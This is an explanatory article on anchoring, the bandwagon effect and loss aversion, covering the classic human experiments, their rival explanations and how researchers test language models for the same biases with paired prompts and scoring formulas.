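# Anchoring, the bandwagon effect and loss aversion in people and in language models

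## What the three biases are and how models are tested for them

Anchoring, the bandwagon effect and loss aversion are cognitive biases. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgements or choices from a stated standard of good reasoning. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning is biased in a similar way, because its error is consistent rather than random. Psychologists and economists first described the three biases through simple experiments on people. Since the early 2020s, researchers have run versions of those experiments on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

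Anchoring is the tendency of a numerical estimate to shift toward a number seen beforehand, called the anchor. For example, someone at a fair might buy raffle ticket number 940 and then guess how many sweets are in a jar. The ticket number has anchored her if she guesses higher than she would have with ticket number 40.

The bandwagon effect is a shift towards a view or option because many others reportedly hold or choose it. For example, a reader who thinks a novel is mediocre goes to a review site to give it two stars, sees that nine thousand people gave it five, and gives it four instead.

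Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. For example, a colleague might offer you a coin flip in which you win $110 on heads and lose $100 on tails. Economists call a bet that can end in either a gain or a loss a mixed gamble. Someone who declines this one because losing $100 matters more to them than winning $110 is loss-averse.

### The standard behind each bias

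We can't call any of these examples a mistake without saying what the right answer would have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* separates descriptive theories, which cover what people decide, from normative theories, which supply the standards for evaluating a decision. An experiment can show what people decide, but the standard for judging it has to come from argument.

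Anchoring is easy to call an error when the starting number carries no information about the quantity being estimated, because such a number should not change the estimate. *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) refers to "random and uninformative starting points". A seller's asking price is not uninformative, so a buyer who lets it change her valuation of a house is not obviously making a mistake, whereas a raffle ticket's number is unrelated to how many sweets are in a jar. Researchers can therefore detect anchoring without counting the sweets. If ticket numbers are irrelevant, people with high tickets and people with low ones should guess the same on average, whatever the true number is.

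Head counts are harder, because other people's opinions often are evidence. A head count should move a judgement only as far as it is evidence for the answer, which depends on how reliable the others are and whether they decided independently. Suppose ten people answer a question with two options, A and B, that seemed equally likely beforehand. Each person is right 60% of the time; seven pick A and three pick B. If they answered independently, each vote shifts the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the margin of four votes puts the odds at 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, in favour of A. If six of the seven copied the seventh, the reported count is still seven to three, but A has only one independent vote against three, and the odds are a little better than 2 to 1 for B. Definitions of the bandwagon effect usually try to separate following the crowd from using its opinions as evidence with a word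 like "simply". *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, defines it as the tendency to adopt behaviours or attitudes "simply because others are doing so".

For loss aversion, the standard is that equal gains and losses should count equally when stakes are small. The coin flip has an expected value (each outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up) of ½ × 110 − ½ × 100 = $5, so accepting it makes money on average. The standard is limited to small stakes because an extra dollar matters less to people who have more money, which can make it reasonable to refuse a large bet even when its expected value is positive. Under logarithmic utility, a common textbook assumption, every doubling of wealth is worth the same. A person with this utility does better by accepting the flip whenever their total wealth W satisfies (W + 110)(W − 100) > W², which means W must be over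 $1,100. If both stakes are multiplied by a thousand, the threshold rises to $1.1 million. Most people would therefore be right to refuse the larger bet, but this reasoning doesn't explain why someone of ordinary means would refuse the small one.

Loss aversion can explain why someone would refuse a coin flip that wins $110 on heads and loses $100 on tails. The loss-aversion coefficient, λ (lambda), measures how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain, so a value of 1 means they count equally. In the simplest version, the flip is worth ½ × 110 − ½ × λ × 100, which is negative when λ exceeds 1.1. A person with a λ of 2 would want at least $200 on heads to accept the same $100 risk.

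### An estimate, other people's views, and a preference

The three biases are different kinds of thing. Anchoring distorts an estimate, such as a guess at the number of sweets in a jar, which can be checked against the true number. The bandwagon effect concerns how someone uses other people's views, and whether they use them badly depends on what those people knew. Loss aversion is a pattern of preference, so there is no true value against which to check how much a person dislikes losing $100.

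The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes accuracy standards, which concern getting the right answer, from coherence standards, which concern whether a person's commitments fit together. If loss aversion is an error at all, it is presumably an error of coherence. The argument that it is an error starts from the fact that a loss is only a loss relative to a reference point. A shop that charges $105 by card and $100 in cash can describe the $5 as a card surcharge or as a cash discount. A customer who resents the surcharge but doesn't mind missing the discount is reacting to the label, since the prices are identical. The usual reply is that dread and regret are unpleasant in themselves, so a person who pays to avoid them is getting something for her money.

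Tests on models tend to need a firmer rule than that. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) counts a model's answer as biased when it rejects a bet with positive expected value because of a possible loss. The rule is clear, but using it means taking a side in the dispute, and it is hard to tell loss aversion from an ordinary dislike of risk by the refusal alone. The man with logarithmic utility would decline the $110 flip if his total wealth were only $900, even with no loss aversion. The paper's rule for the bandwagon effect is also strict. The unbiased answer evaluates the evidence independently of the majority, which leaves little room for cases where the majority's view is itself evidence.

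### Where the concepts come from

The concepts of anchoring and loss aversion come from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose line of research is called "heuristics and biases". In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they illustrated heuristics, or rules of thumb, with the way people judge distance. People rely partly on how sharp an object looks, which works fairly well but leads them to overestimate distances when visibility is poor. Tversky and Kahneman argued that anchoring arises when people start from an initial value and adjust it too little. In 1979 they introduced loss aversion as part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options.

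Tversky and Kahneman thought heuristics were "quite useful" in general, but the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that their programme classes every bias as an error when some biases help people judge well in the environments they live in. Kahneman and Tversky answered that the disagreement was about terminology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with Gigerenzer on that narrower point, treating the dispute as a substantive one about which standard applies.

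The idea of the bandwagon effect comes from both social psychology and economics. Social psychologists studied conformity, in which people change their answers towards a group's answer. In economics, Harvey Leibenstein defined the effect in 1950 as the extent to which demand for a good rises because others are consuming it too, according to *Bandwagons and Market Demand* (Gisser, McClure and colleagues, 2009). That definition doesn't imply a mistake. For example, a child has a good reason to want the football stickers that everyone else is collecting, because there will be someone to swap with.

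### What a language model does

A language model (often called a large language model, or LLM) is an AI system that predicts text. It takes in some text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. This produces a base model, which only continues text; given an exam question, it may well continue with another one. Post-training then makes the model follow instructions and answer helpfully. Developers use examples of instructions with good answers, and they also use people's judgements of the model's own answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.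 In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) say that human biases probably enter the model throughout this procedure. A reasoning model is trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. For a bet, those steps might include calculating the bet's expected value.

The same prompt can produce different answers because the software usually picks each next word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable word, so a repeated prompt gives the same or nearly the same answer.

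Running a model at temperature 0 makes an experiment easy to reproduce, but it hides how much an anchor shifts the probabilities of different answers. Suppose a model gives the answer "40%" a probability of 0.46 and "50%" a probability of 0.44. An anchor that swaps those two probabilities changes the answer at temperature 0 by ten points. An anchor that cuts the probability of "40%" from 0.9 to 0.6 has a much larger effect on the probabilities but leaves the answer at temperature 0 unchanged. Weerasekara and colleagues, who ran their models at temperature 0, concede that the single answer can be a poor summary when several options are nearly tied. Researchers can address this by sampling many answers and comparing their distributions.

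### Control and treatment prompts

The basic test compares two versions of one question. The control prompt contains the plain question. The treatment prompt is identical except for the feature the researcher suspects of causing the bias.

In an invented example, the control prompt reads: "A town library is dividing up its budget for new books. What percentage should go to children's books? Answer with a number." The treatment prompt adds a sentence at the front: "The last visitor left her coat in locker 85." The researcher sends each prompt 200 times, each time in a new conversation. The model has no memory of earlier conversations, so it can serve as its own comparison group, whereas a person would remember having already answered.

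If the control answers average 38 and the treatment answers average 46, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each set, the standard error of the difference is √(10²/200 + 10²/200) = 1 point, so chance is a very poor explanation for the 8-point gap. This comparison doesn't require deciding how much a library should spend on children's books. The gap might not be due to anchoring, though, because adding any sentence to the prompt could conceivably raise the answers. A third prompt that mentions locker 5 would help settle this, because an anchor of 5 should lower them.

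A bandwagon test works the same way. The treatment includes a sentence saying that most of the staff favour one of two options, and ideally there is another version in which most favour the other. For loss aversion, the treatment can be the coin flip to win $110 or lose $100, and the control a choice between $100 for certain and a flip for $210 or nothing. Every outcome in the control is $100 higher, so none is a loss. At stakes this small, someone who weighs gains and losses equally should make the same choice in both.

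Malberg and colleagues automated the design for 30 biases. In their anchoring test the model plays a manager who must allocate a resource, with options from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment prompt first raises the question of whether the manager intends to allocate more than a certain percentage, 87 in their printed example. They varied the story instead of resending one prompt: 200 management scenarios with five tests each give 1,000 pairs of prompts per bias. Each pair gets a score between −1 and 1:

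m = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the control and treatment answers, y₁ and y₂ are reference values, and k sets the direction and scale. If both reference values are the anchor of 87 and k is 1, a model that moves from 40 to 60 goes from 47 points away from the anchor to 27, and scores 20/47, or about 0.43. A model that moves from 80 to 90 goes from 7 points away to 3, and scores 4/7, or about 0.57. The smaller move scores higher because it started closer to the anchor, so these scores do not directly measure how far an answer shifted.

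If answers scatter at random, some pairs will score above zero and some below, and a plain average lets them cancel. Weerasekara and colleagues use the same score but average its absolute value, so random scatter adds up and can look like bias. They also reverse the order of the options in half the cases, to guard against a model's tendency to favour an option because of its place in the list.

Tests that share a name can also differ in what the treatment prompt adds. In *Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025), the bandwagon prompt includes a statement that most people prefer an answer that is in fact incorrect. Following the crowd therefore always lowers accuracy, even where trusting it would have been sensible. The paper's loss-aversion prompt adds a warning of severe punishments for a wrong decision but offers no gain to weigh against them.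 A model that becomes cautious may only be responding to the higher stakes, and λ can't be calculated from its answers.

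## Anchoring in people

### The 1974 experiments

The best-known anchoring experiment used a wheel of fortune. Tversky and Kahneman spun it in front of their participants to produce a number between 0 and 100, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. Next, the participants estimated the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose number was 10 and 45 in the group whose number was 65, even though the participants had no good reason to treat a number from a wheel as a clue. Payments for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

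Tversky and Kahneman also found anchoring when they didn't supply an anchor. They gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320. In five seconds, a student can do a few multiplications from the left. The first four numbers give 1,680 in the descending order but only 24 in the ascending one. On Tversky and Kahneman's account, the students extrapolated from their partial products but didn't go far enough. A partial product is a sensible starting point, unlike the number on a wheel, so the mistake here was adjusting too little.

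### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), turned the wheel design into a way of measuring anchoring. They first had a calibration group estimate each quantity with no anchor. They then set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of those estimates and the high anchor at the 85th, which made the anchors for the height of Mount Everest about as extreme as those for the top speed of a house cat. Their anchoring index compares how far apart the estimates end up with how far apart the anchors were:

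anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. The index averaged just under 0.5 across Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions.

The index depends partly on where the experimenter sets the anchors. Even absurd anchors affect estimates. People guess a higher age for Mahatma Gandhi after considering whether he lived to 140. But making an absurd anchor more extreme moves estimates only a little further, while it widens the gap between the anchors in the index's denominator, so the index falls. Setting the anchors by percentile limits this problem.

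### Rival explanations

Anchoring may happen because people take the anchor as a hint. If a quizmaster asks whether a river is longer or shorter than 3,000 kilometres, it's reasonable to suppose the answer is near 3,000. This probably explains some anchoring in everyday life. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack argue in the textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* that it can't explain all anchoring, because anchors also influence people who know the anchors are random or can see that they are ridiculous.

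Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. In a later version of this explanation, people start at the anchor and adjust until they reach a value that seems plausible. Someone who finds anything from 25% to 45% plausible will stop at 45% when adjusting down from 65%, and at 25% when adjusting up from 10%. This version implies that an already plausible anchor should have no effect, since people have no reason to move away from it, but Mussweiler and colleagues point out that plausible anchors do have an effect.

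Insufficient adjustment also implies that people in a hurry will end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies (with hypotheses and methods published before data collection) with 898 participants. In one study, some participants had seven seconds to answer each question. They took 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 for people with no limit, but the anchors did not affect their answers significantly more. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. Anchoring was inconsistent or absent in the two studies where people marked a visual scale or picked one of two answers instead of typing a number. Röseler and colleagues reject the idea that people adjust steadily in one direction,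 but they still favour some kind of adjustment, in which people move back and forth.

Mussweiler and Strack proposed that anchoring works through selective accessibility, a kind of selective recall. People who consider whether the African share of the United Nations could be 65% think of facts that would fit, such as the size of the continent, and those facts are still fresh when they make their estimate. The anchor should then matter most when the remembered facts bear on the later question. Consistent with this, comparing the height of the Brandenburg Gate with a number affects later estimates of its height more than estimates of its width. To look for the recalled facts more directly, Mussweiler and Strack asked people whether the average German car cost more or less than 40,000 marks, or than 20,000, and then timed how fast they recognised various words. People were quicker to recognise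 words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW" after the high anchor, and words linked to cheap cars after the low one.

This evidence was ingenious, but the theory behind it has done poorly in later tests. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments with a test that should have revealed selective recall, and a fifth with a different method. They found no sign of selective recall in any of the five, although the anchoring effect itself was very robust. The theory does have some support. It implies that anchoring should disappear if the estimation question already brings to mind the same facts as the comparison, and Bahník and Strack (2016) reported a result of this kind in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*.

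According to Frederick and Mochon's scale distortion theory, an anchor changes how people use the response scale rather than what they believe about the object. After someone thinks about 1,000 kilograms, 200 kilograms seems light, so they choose a larger number to describe a fairly heavy animal. *Variations on anchoring* recounts Frederick and Mochon's finding that estimating a wolf's weight influenced a later estimate of a giraffe's weight only if both answers used the same scale. Such a distortion should be brief, because the next number on the scale should replace it. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had people compare thirteen objects with thirteen random anchors on one scale before they gave their estimates. Each object's own anchor still influenced its estimate, despite the other numbers in between. This result is hard to explain by scale distortion and easier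 to explain by selective recall, so each of these theories has at least one result that it has difficulty explaining.

### Stopping early as a sensible choice

Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and their colleagues accept that people adjust too little to reach the right answer, but argue that stopping early can be a good use of limited time. In their model, a person makes a series of small random adjustments and is more likely to keep those that lead to a more probable value. Each adjustment takes the same amount of time, but later ones reduce the error less. The best number of adjustments minimises the sum of the expected penalty for error and the penalty for time spent.

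A simplified example shows why some bias remains. Suppose an anchor is 40 points from the right answer, each step of adjustment removes 20% of the remaining distance, and a step is worth the effort only if it removes more than one point. The first step removes 8 points, the tenth removes about 1.07, and the eleventh would remove only 0.86. A sensible person therefore stops after ten steps, still 4.3 points short on the anchor's side. If a step has to remove more than two points to be worth the effort, the best place to stop is after seven steps, 8.4 points short.

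The model implies that people should adjust less when taking time is penalized and more when errors are. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* with a game in which online participants predicted when a commuter's bus would leave. In some rounds they lost points for every second they took, and in some they lost points for inaccuracy. In one experiment participants had no anchor, so the researchers inferred a starting point from the pattern of answers. Participants moved 50.7% of the way from that starting point to the correct time when there was no time penalty, and 31.0% when there was one. In another experiment, participants first said whether the commuter would leave before or after a stated time. The time penalty reduced the adjustment from 37.2% to 28.2%. The error penalty raised it from 30.0% to 44.4%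 when there was no time penalty, and from 24.5% to 32.0% when there was one.

These percentages probably overstate how much of the error is anchoring. Nobody can foresee a random delay, so even an ideal forecaster would guess too late for the buses that left promptly and too early for the ones that left very late. That would look like insufficient adjustment from a point in the middle. The effect of the charges is harder to explain without anchoring, though people who hurry may also just read the timetable less carefully. Röseler, Incerti and their co-authors doubt that the task is similar enough to ordinary anchoring experiments to count as one. Their failure to find an effect of time pressure also counts against this model, though not decisively, because a deadline forces people to answer, while a charge lets them choose when to stop.

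If Lieder and his colleagues are right, whether anchoring is an error depends on whether we judge the accuracy of the estimate or the person's use of time. The estimate is still wrong in a predictable direction, but the person may have had no better way to use the time.

### How large the effect is

Researchers disagree about why anchoring happens, but the evidence that it happens remains strong. Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect is a Hedges' g of 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. It remains large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and leave out dull ones.

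Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average estimates divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a slight correction for small samples. Suppose people are guessing the number of sweets in a jar, and the guesses within each group have a standard deviation of 200. A g of 0.825 means that people with high-numbered raffle tickets guess 165 more sweets on average than people with low-numbered ones. If the guesses follow a bell curve, the average person with a high number guesses higher than about 80% of the people with low numbers. Unlike the anchoring index, g doesn't measure the difference between the average estimates as a share of the difference between the anchors.

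The effect also varies widely around the average. Schley and Weingarten estimated that about 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. They found smaller effects, or none, when the anchor was a random number, when it measured something different from the quantity in question, and when people saw a number only in passing. An early experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggested that passing exposure was enough. Participants copied out five pages of either words or numbers between 4,421 and 4,579, and those who copied numbers gave higher estimates of how many students at their university would get cancer in the next 40 years. The larger body of evidence suggests that anchoring from passing exposure is weak or unreliable.

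Anchoring is weaker when the anchor is a random number. Many of the non-random anchors in this literature could reasonably pass for information, so some of the shift they cause may be a sensible response to a hint. The average g of 0.825 therefore doesn't measure how irrational people are.

Schley and Weingarten also found smaller effects in studies that paid for accuracy or tried to counteract the bias. But studies that pay participants may differ from other studies in many ways, so *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* varied the conditions experimentally in a preregistered project with 1,968 participants. Attempts to counteract the bias still reduced it, but incentives had little or no effect. People who felt they knew more about the subject showed less anchoring, while people who had to do a second mental task at the same time showed more. This pattern fits insufficient adjustment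 better than selective recall, and Lieder's model also predicts the effect of the second task.

### Prices, prison sentences and individual differences

Anchoring looks weaker when people say what they would pay for something. In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported that an arbitrary number, taken from participants' social security numbers, strongly influenced how much they would pay for ordinary consumer goods. *Replicating anchoring effects*, by Collins, quotes a later attempt to replicate this by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, who found very weak anchoring for goods and none for lotteries. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) combined 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell, and found a moderate overall effect, smaller than the early reports had suggested. Non-random anchors were again associated with stronger effects, and using real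 money made no discernible difference.

Professional training doesn't necessarily protect people from anchoring. Mussweiler and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which trial judges, with more than 15 years of experience on average, considered a sentencing demand of either 34 or 12 months for the same crime. The judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, which is roughly a third of the 22-month gap between the demands and similar to the proportion in the wheel experiment. The judges knew that the demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor, so it lacked the information that a real prosecutor's demand carries. Law students showed an effect of similar size. This seems to conflict with the finding that knowledge reduces anchoring, but legal knowledge may not make it much clearer how many months a particular crime deserves.

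Researchers have not found a good way to measure whether some people are more susceptible to anchoring than others. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, reanalysed 41 studies in which 9,825 people had each answered several anchoring questions. The average correlation between a person's susceptibility on one question and on another was about 0.13. At that level, a test would need about 17 questions to reach the usual minimum for reliability, according to the standard formula for test length, but the median study had six.

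The few reliable scores mostly seemed to measure something other than susceptibility to anchoring. For instance, if a study uses only high anchors, anyone who tends to guess big numbers will look susceptible on every question. Reports that anchoring is related to intelligence or personality therefore rely on questionable measurements. The low correlations could mean that anchors affect everyone about equally, or that a person's susceptibility changes from one question to the next.

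## Following the majority in people

A majority may well know something about the question, unlike a wheel of fortune, which holds no information about the United Nations, so it is harder to say when following a majority is a mistake. It also depends on the kind of following, because researchers use the word "bandwagon" for shoppers who buy what others buy, for voters who shift towards the leader in the polls, and for people who drop their own answer when a group gives a different one.

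### Shoppers and voters

Leibenstein's bandwagon effect is about shoppers. He thought they copied each other to be fashionable, or to be like the people they wanted to associate with. Gisser and colleagues use a simple formula for how this multiplies demand. Suppose n identical shoppers would each buy f units at a given price if they ignored each other, and every unit someone else buys makes a shopper want c units more. Each then buys q = f + c(n − 1)q units, which gives

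q = f / (1 − c(n − 1))

If c(n − 1) is 0.5, everyone buys twice as much as they would without the bandwagon effect. If c(n − 1) is greater than 1, the formula gives negative purchases. Gisser and colleagues use this result to criticize a 1991 model by the economist Gary Becker, in which a strong bandwagon effect can make demand rise with price. They knew of only one attempt to measure a bandwagon effect in demand. It studied vanity licence plates and found that sales fell as prices rose.

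In politics, the bandwagon effect is a shift of votes towards whoever is ahead. The evidence for it is mixed, partly because some voters move towards the party that is behind (the underdog effect), and the two shifts can cancel out in the totals. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, cite strong evidence on both sides. In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, technical faults delayed some voters until after the first results were out, and their votes suggested a sizeable bandwagon effect. In India, states banned the publication of polls at different times, and trailing parties had more support in states where people could still see them.

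A clear rise in the leader's share of the vote doesn't always mean that people changed their minds. Some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had made the result public. In *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015) estimate that knowing the exit polls lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. They also found more support for the expected winner among people who did vote. But the winner's share would also rise if the people who stayed home were the loser's supporters.

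Lammers and his co-authors asked 1,007 Polish voters how they intended to vote a month before the 2019 parliamentary election, and how they had actually voted afterwards. Voters who scored low on a quiz about Polish politics were more likely to switch to a leading party, but switching wasn't associated with a need to belong. Two simulated elections, in which the researchers manipulated expertise, gave similar results. These voters seem to have relied on the rule of thumb that the majority is usually right, which isn't foolish for someone who knows little about the parties.

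### Asch's line experiments

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on conformity to a group's answer. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine male students who sat in a classroom and judged which of three lines was as long as a fourth. They answered aloud in turn, and all but one were following Asch's instructions. The remaining student usually sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all chose the same wrong line, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches.

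The task was easy. Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956) reports that 37 students who wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's made errors in 0.7% of these 12 comparisons. The 123 students who faced a unanimous majority made errors in 36.8% of them.

Individual students varied widely around that average. Twenty-nine of the 123 never went along with the majority, six did so all 12 times, and the median was three times. So about 75% of the students conformed at least once, and 95% defied the majority at least once. According to The Psychologist, Griggs reviewed 20 textbooks and found that 16 mentioned the 75% figure and none mentioned the 95%.

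Asch then varied the size of the majority. Students gave wrong answers only 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Larger majorities hardly changed the rate, which was 37.1% with seven opponents and 31.2% with fifteen. If the students had treated each opponent as an independent witness, fifteen should have been much more persuasive than three. But many of those who gave in suspected that the others were "sheep" following whoever answered first, and in that case fifteen opponents provide little more evidence than one.

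The majority's unanimity mattered more than its size. When one other person gave the right answers, participants made only a quarter as many errors. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), Asch's 1951 report has an even steeper drop, from about 32% to 5.5%. After six rounds with such an ally, 18 of 27 participants had made no errors, but when he joined the majority, they gave in about as often as people who had never had an ally. Errors rose less if he instead left the room with the excuse of an appointment with the dean.

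A dissenter reduced errors even when he was wrong. In one version he always chose a line further from the correct length than the majority's choice, and errors still fell to 9%. His answer showed that someone in the room could be mistaken and that a person could disagree without serious consequences, though it was no evidence for the right line.

### Replications and payment

Later studies have replicated Asch's result, though generally with lower error rates. A meta-analysis by Bond and Smith found an average error rate of 25% across 44 close replications. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report a larger replication at the University of Bern, with 202 students in the analysis. Each student judged ten sets of lines alongside five confederates, who gave wrong answers on six of the sets. The students answered incorrectly 33% of the time on those six.

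Franzen and Mader also paid about half of the students one Swiss franc for each correct answer, on top of a fixed 20 francs. Those students had an error rate of 25%. Payment reduced conformity but didn't remove it, although a franc is a small sum and a larger one might have reduced conformity further. No group of students judged the lines alone. Some of the comparisons were deliberately difficult, so a few of the errors may have been honest misjudgements.

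The same students then answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics after hearing the confederates' answers. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of the students agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. The average difference across the five questions was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader treat this as close to the result for lines, but the two figures measure different things. The 38 points are the difference between students who heard "yes" and students who heard "no". If both answers had equal influence, each shifted opinion by about 19 points.

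### Following to be right and following to fit in

Asch interviewed his participants afterwards, and those who had gone along with the majority gave different reasons. Some had concluded "I am wrong, they are right". Others hadn't wanted to spoil his results, or thought that their disagreement revealed some deficiency they had to hide. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) separated informational influence, which is following others because they may be right, from normative influence, which is following them to be accepted or to avoid disapproval. Earlier work had mostly not distinguished them.

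Informational and normative influence can lead people to give the same answer while believing different things. According to the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally changes what people privately think. A student under purely normative influence might call out "line two" while still sure that the answer is line three.

An experimenter can separate normative from informational influence by changing the social pressure against disagreeing while keeping the evidence the same. Deutsch and Gerard put participants in separate booths, where they answered anonymously by pressing a button. The others' answers were as informative as they were face to face, but disagreeing was no longer embarrassing. Participants made fewer errors than when answering face to face, though they still made some. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models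 Exhibit Normative Conformity*, add that normative influence grows when people expect others to evaluate them or expect to meet them again, and they vary the same conditions in tests on language models.

Experiments can also vary who the others are. Soffer and colleagues summarise a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues in which people gave an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time when group membership played no part. This rose to 58% when the majority belonged to their own group and fell to 8% when it belonged to another. Outsiders can presumably see a line just as well, so informational influence alone does not easily explain such a large difference.

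Paying people for correct answers can also help show whether they follow a majority to be right or to fit in, because it gives them more reason to be right. On an easy task, people who want the money should rely on their own judgment, while on a hard one they may do better by following the group. According to Franzen and Mader, Baron and colleagues found this pattern in 1996 with an eyewitness task. Payment cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. The experiment had only 90 participants, split between four conditions. In a later online study by Bhanot and Williamson, 391 people answered trivia questions after being shown the most popular answer, and payment made them agree with it more often. Franzen and Mader think their own result casts doubt on these findings, but it may not, because someone who doesn't know a piece of trivia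 has more reason to consult the majority than someone who can see the lines in their experiment.

### How sensible people can all be wrong

In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that a whole line of people can make the same mistake even if each person reasons well. For example, hikers might arrive one at a time at a fork where only one path, A or B, leads to the hut. Each has a private clue that is right two times in three. Each can see which path earlier hikers took, but not the clues those hikers had.

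The first hiker follows her clue. If the second hiker's clue disagrees with the first hiker's choice, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can suppose that he goes with his own clue. Two hikers who both took A must therefore both have had clues for A. You come third, and your clue favours B. Each clue shifts the odds by a factor of (2/3)/(1/3) = 2, so the odds in favour of A are

2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1

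A is the better choice, even though your own clue points the other way. If the second hiker would instead have tossed a coin when undecided, his choice is weaker evidence, but the odds still favour A by 5 to 4.

The fourth hiker sees three people on path A. Your choice gives her no extra information, because you would have taken A whatever your clue was. She is in the same position you were in, so she takes A too, and so does everyone after her. This is called an information cascade. The hundredth hiker sees 99 people on path A, but only the first two choices are evidence.

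The first two clues are both wrong one time in nine and both right four times in nine. Otherwise they disagree and cancel out, and the third hiker is in the same position as the first. Cascades therefore lead to the wrong path one time in five. A late hiker who follows the others is right 80% of the time, compared with 67% if she relies on her own clue, so following them is sensible. But if 101 hikers had written down their clues before seeing anyone else's choice, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand. Hikers in a cascade lose that accuracy because their choices no longer reveal their own clues.

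A cascade is also fragile. Suppose a hiker arrives with a map that is right nine times in ten and favours B. The first two choices favour A by 4 to 1 and her map favours B by 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 9 to 4 for B, and she should take B however many people have taken A.

### The music-download experiment

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested how other people's choices influence participants on a website rather than in a group sitting together. The 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were divided into eight separate "worlds" and also saw how many times people in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads, so the researchers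 could in effect run the experiment eight times from the same starting point.

Seeing the counts made the popular songs more popular and the unpopular ones less so. It also made success harder to predict, because different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the website ranked the songs by downloads. The researchers measured quality by downloads among people who saw no counts. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could rank almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", which ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

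In a 2008 follow-up, Salganik and Watts showed new participants a reversed ranking, so that the least popular songs seemed to be the most popular. Most songs then did well or badly according to their false rank, although some of the best gradually recovered.

Normative influence was probably weak here, since participants chose songs for themselves and the website showed only download totals. They may have used the totals as evidence of quality or just to decide what to listen to first. Either is reasonable with 48 unknown songs and limited time. But early downloads, which were partly due to luck, attracted more listeners, so the later totals made a song's lead look better supported than it was.

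### When following the majority is a bias

Following a majority is a bias in judgement when someone who is trying to be right gives the majority's opinion more weight than it deserves as evidence. The student who names the wrong line to avoid embarrassment doesn't show this bias, because he hasn't misjudged the line. He may be wrong to put comfort before honesty, which is a different kind of mistake.

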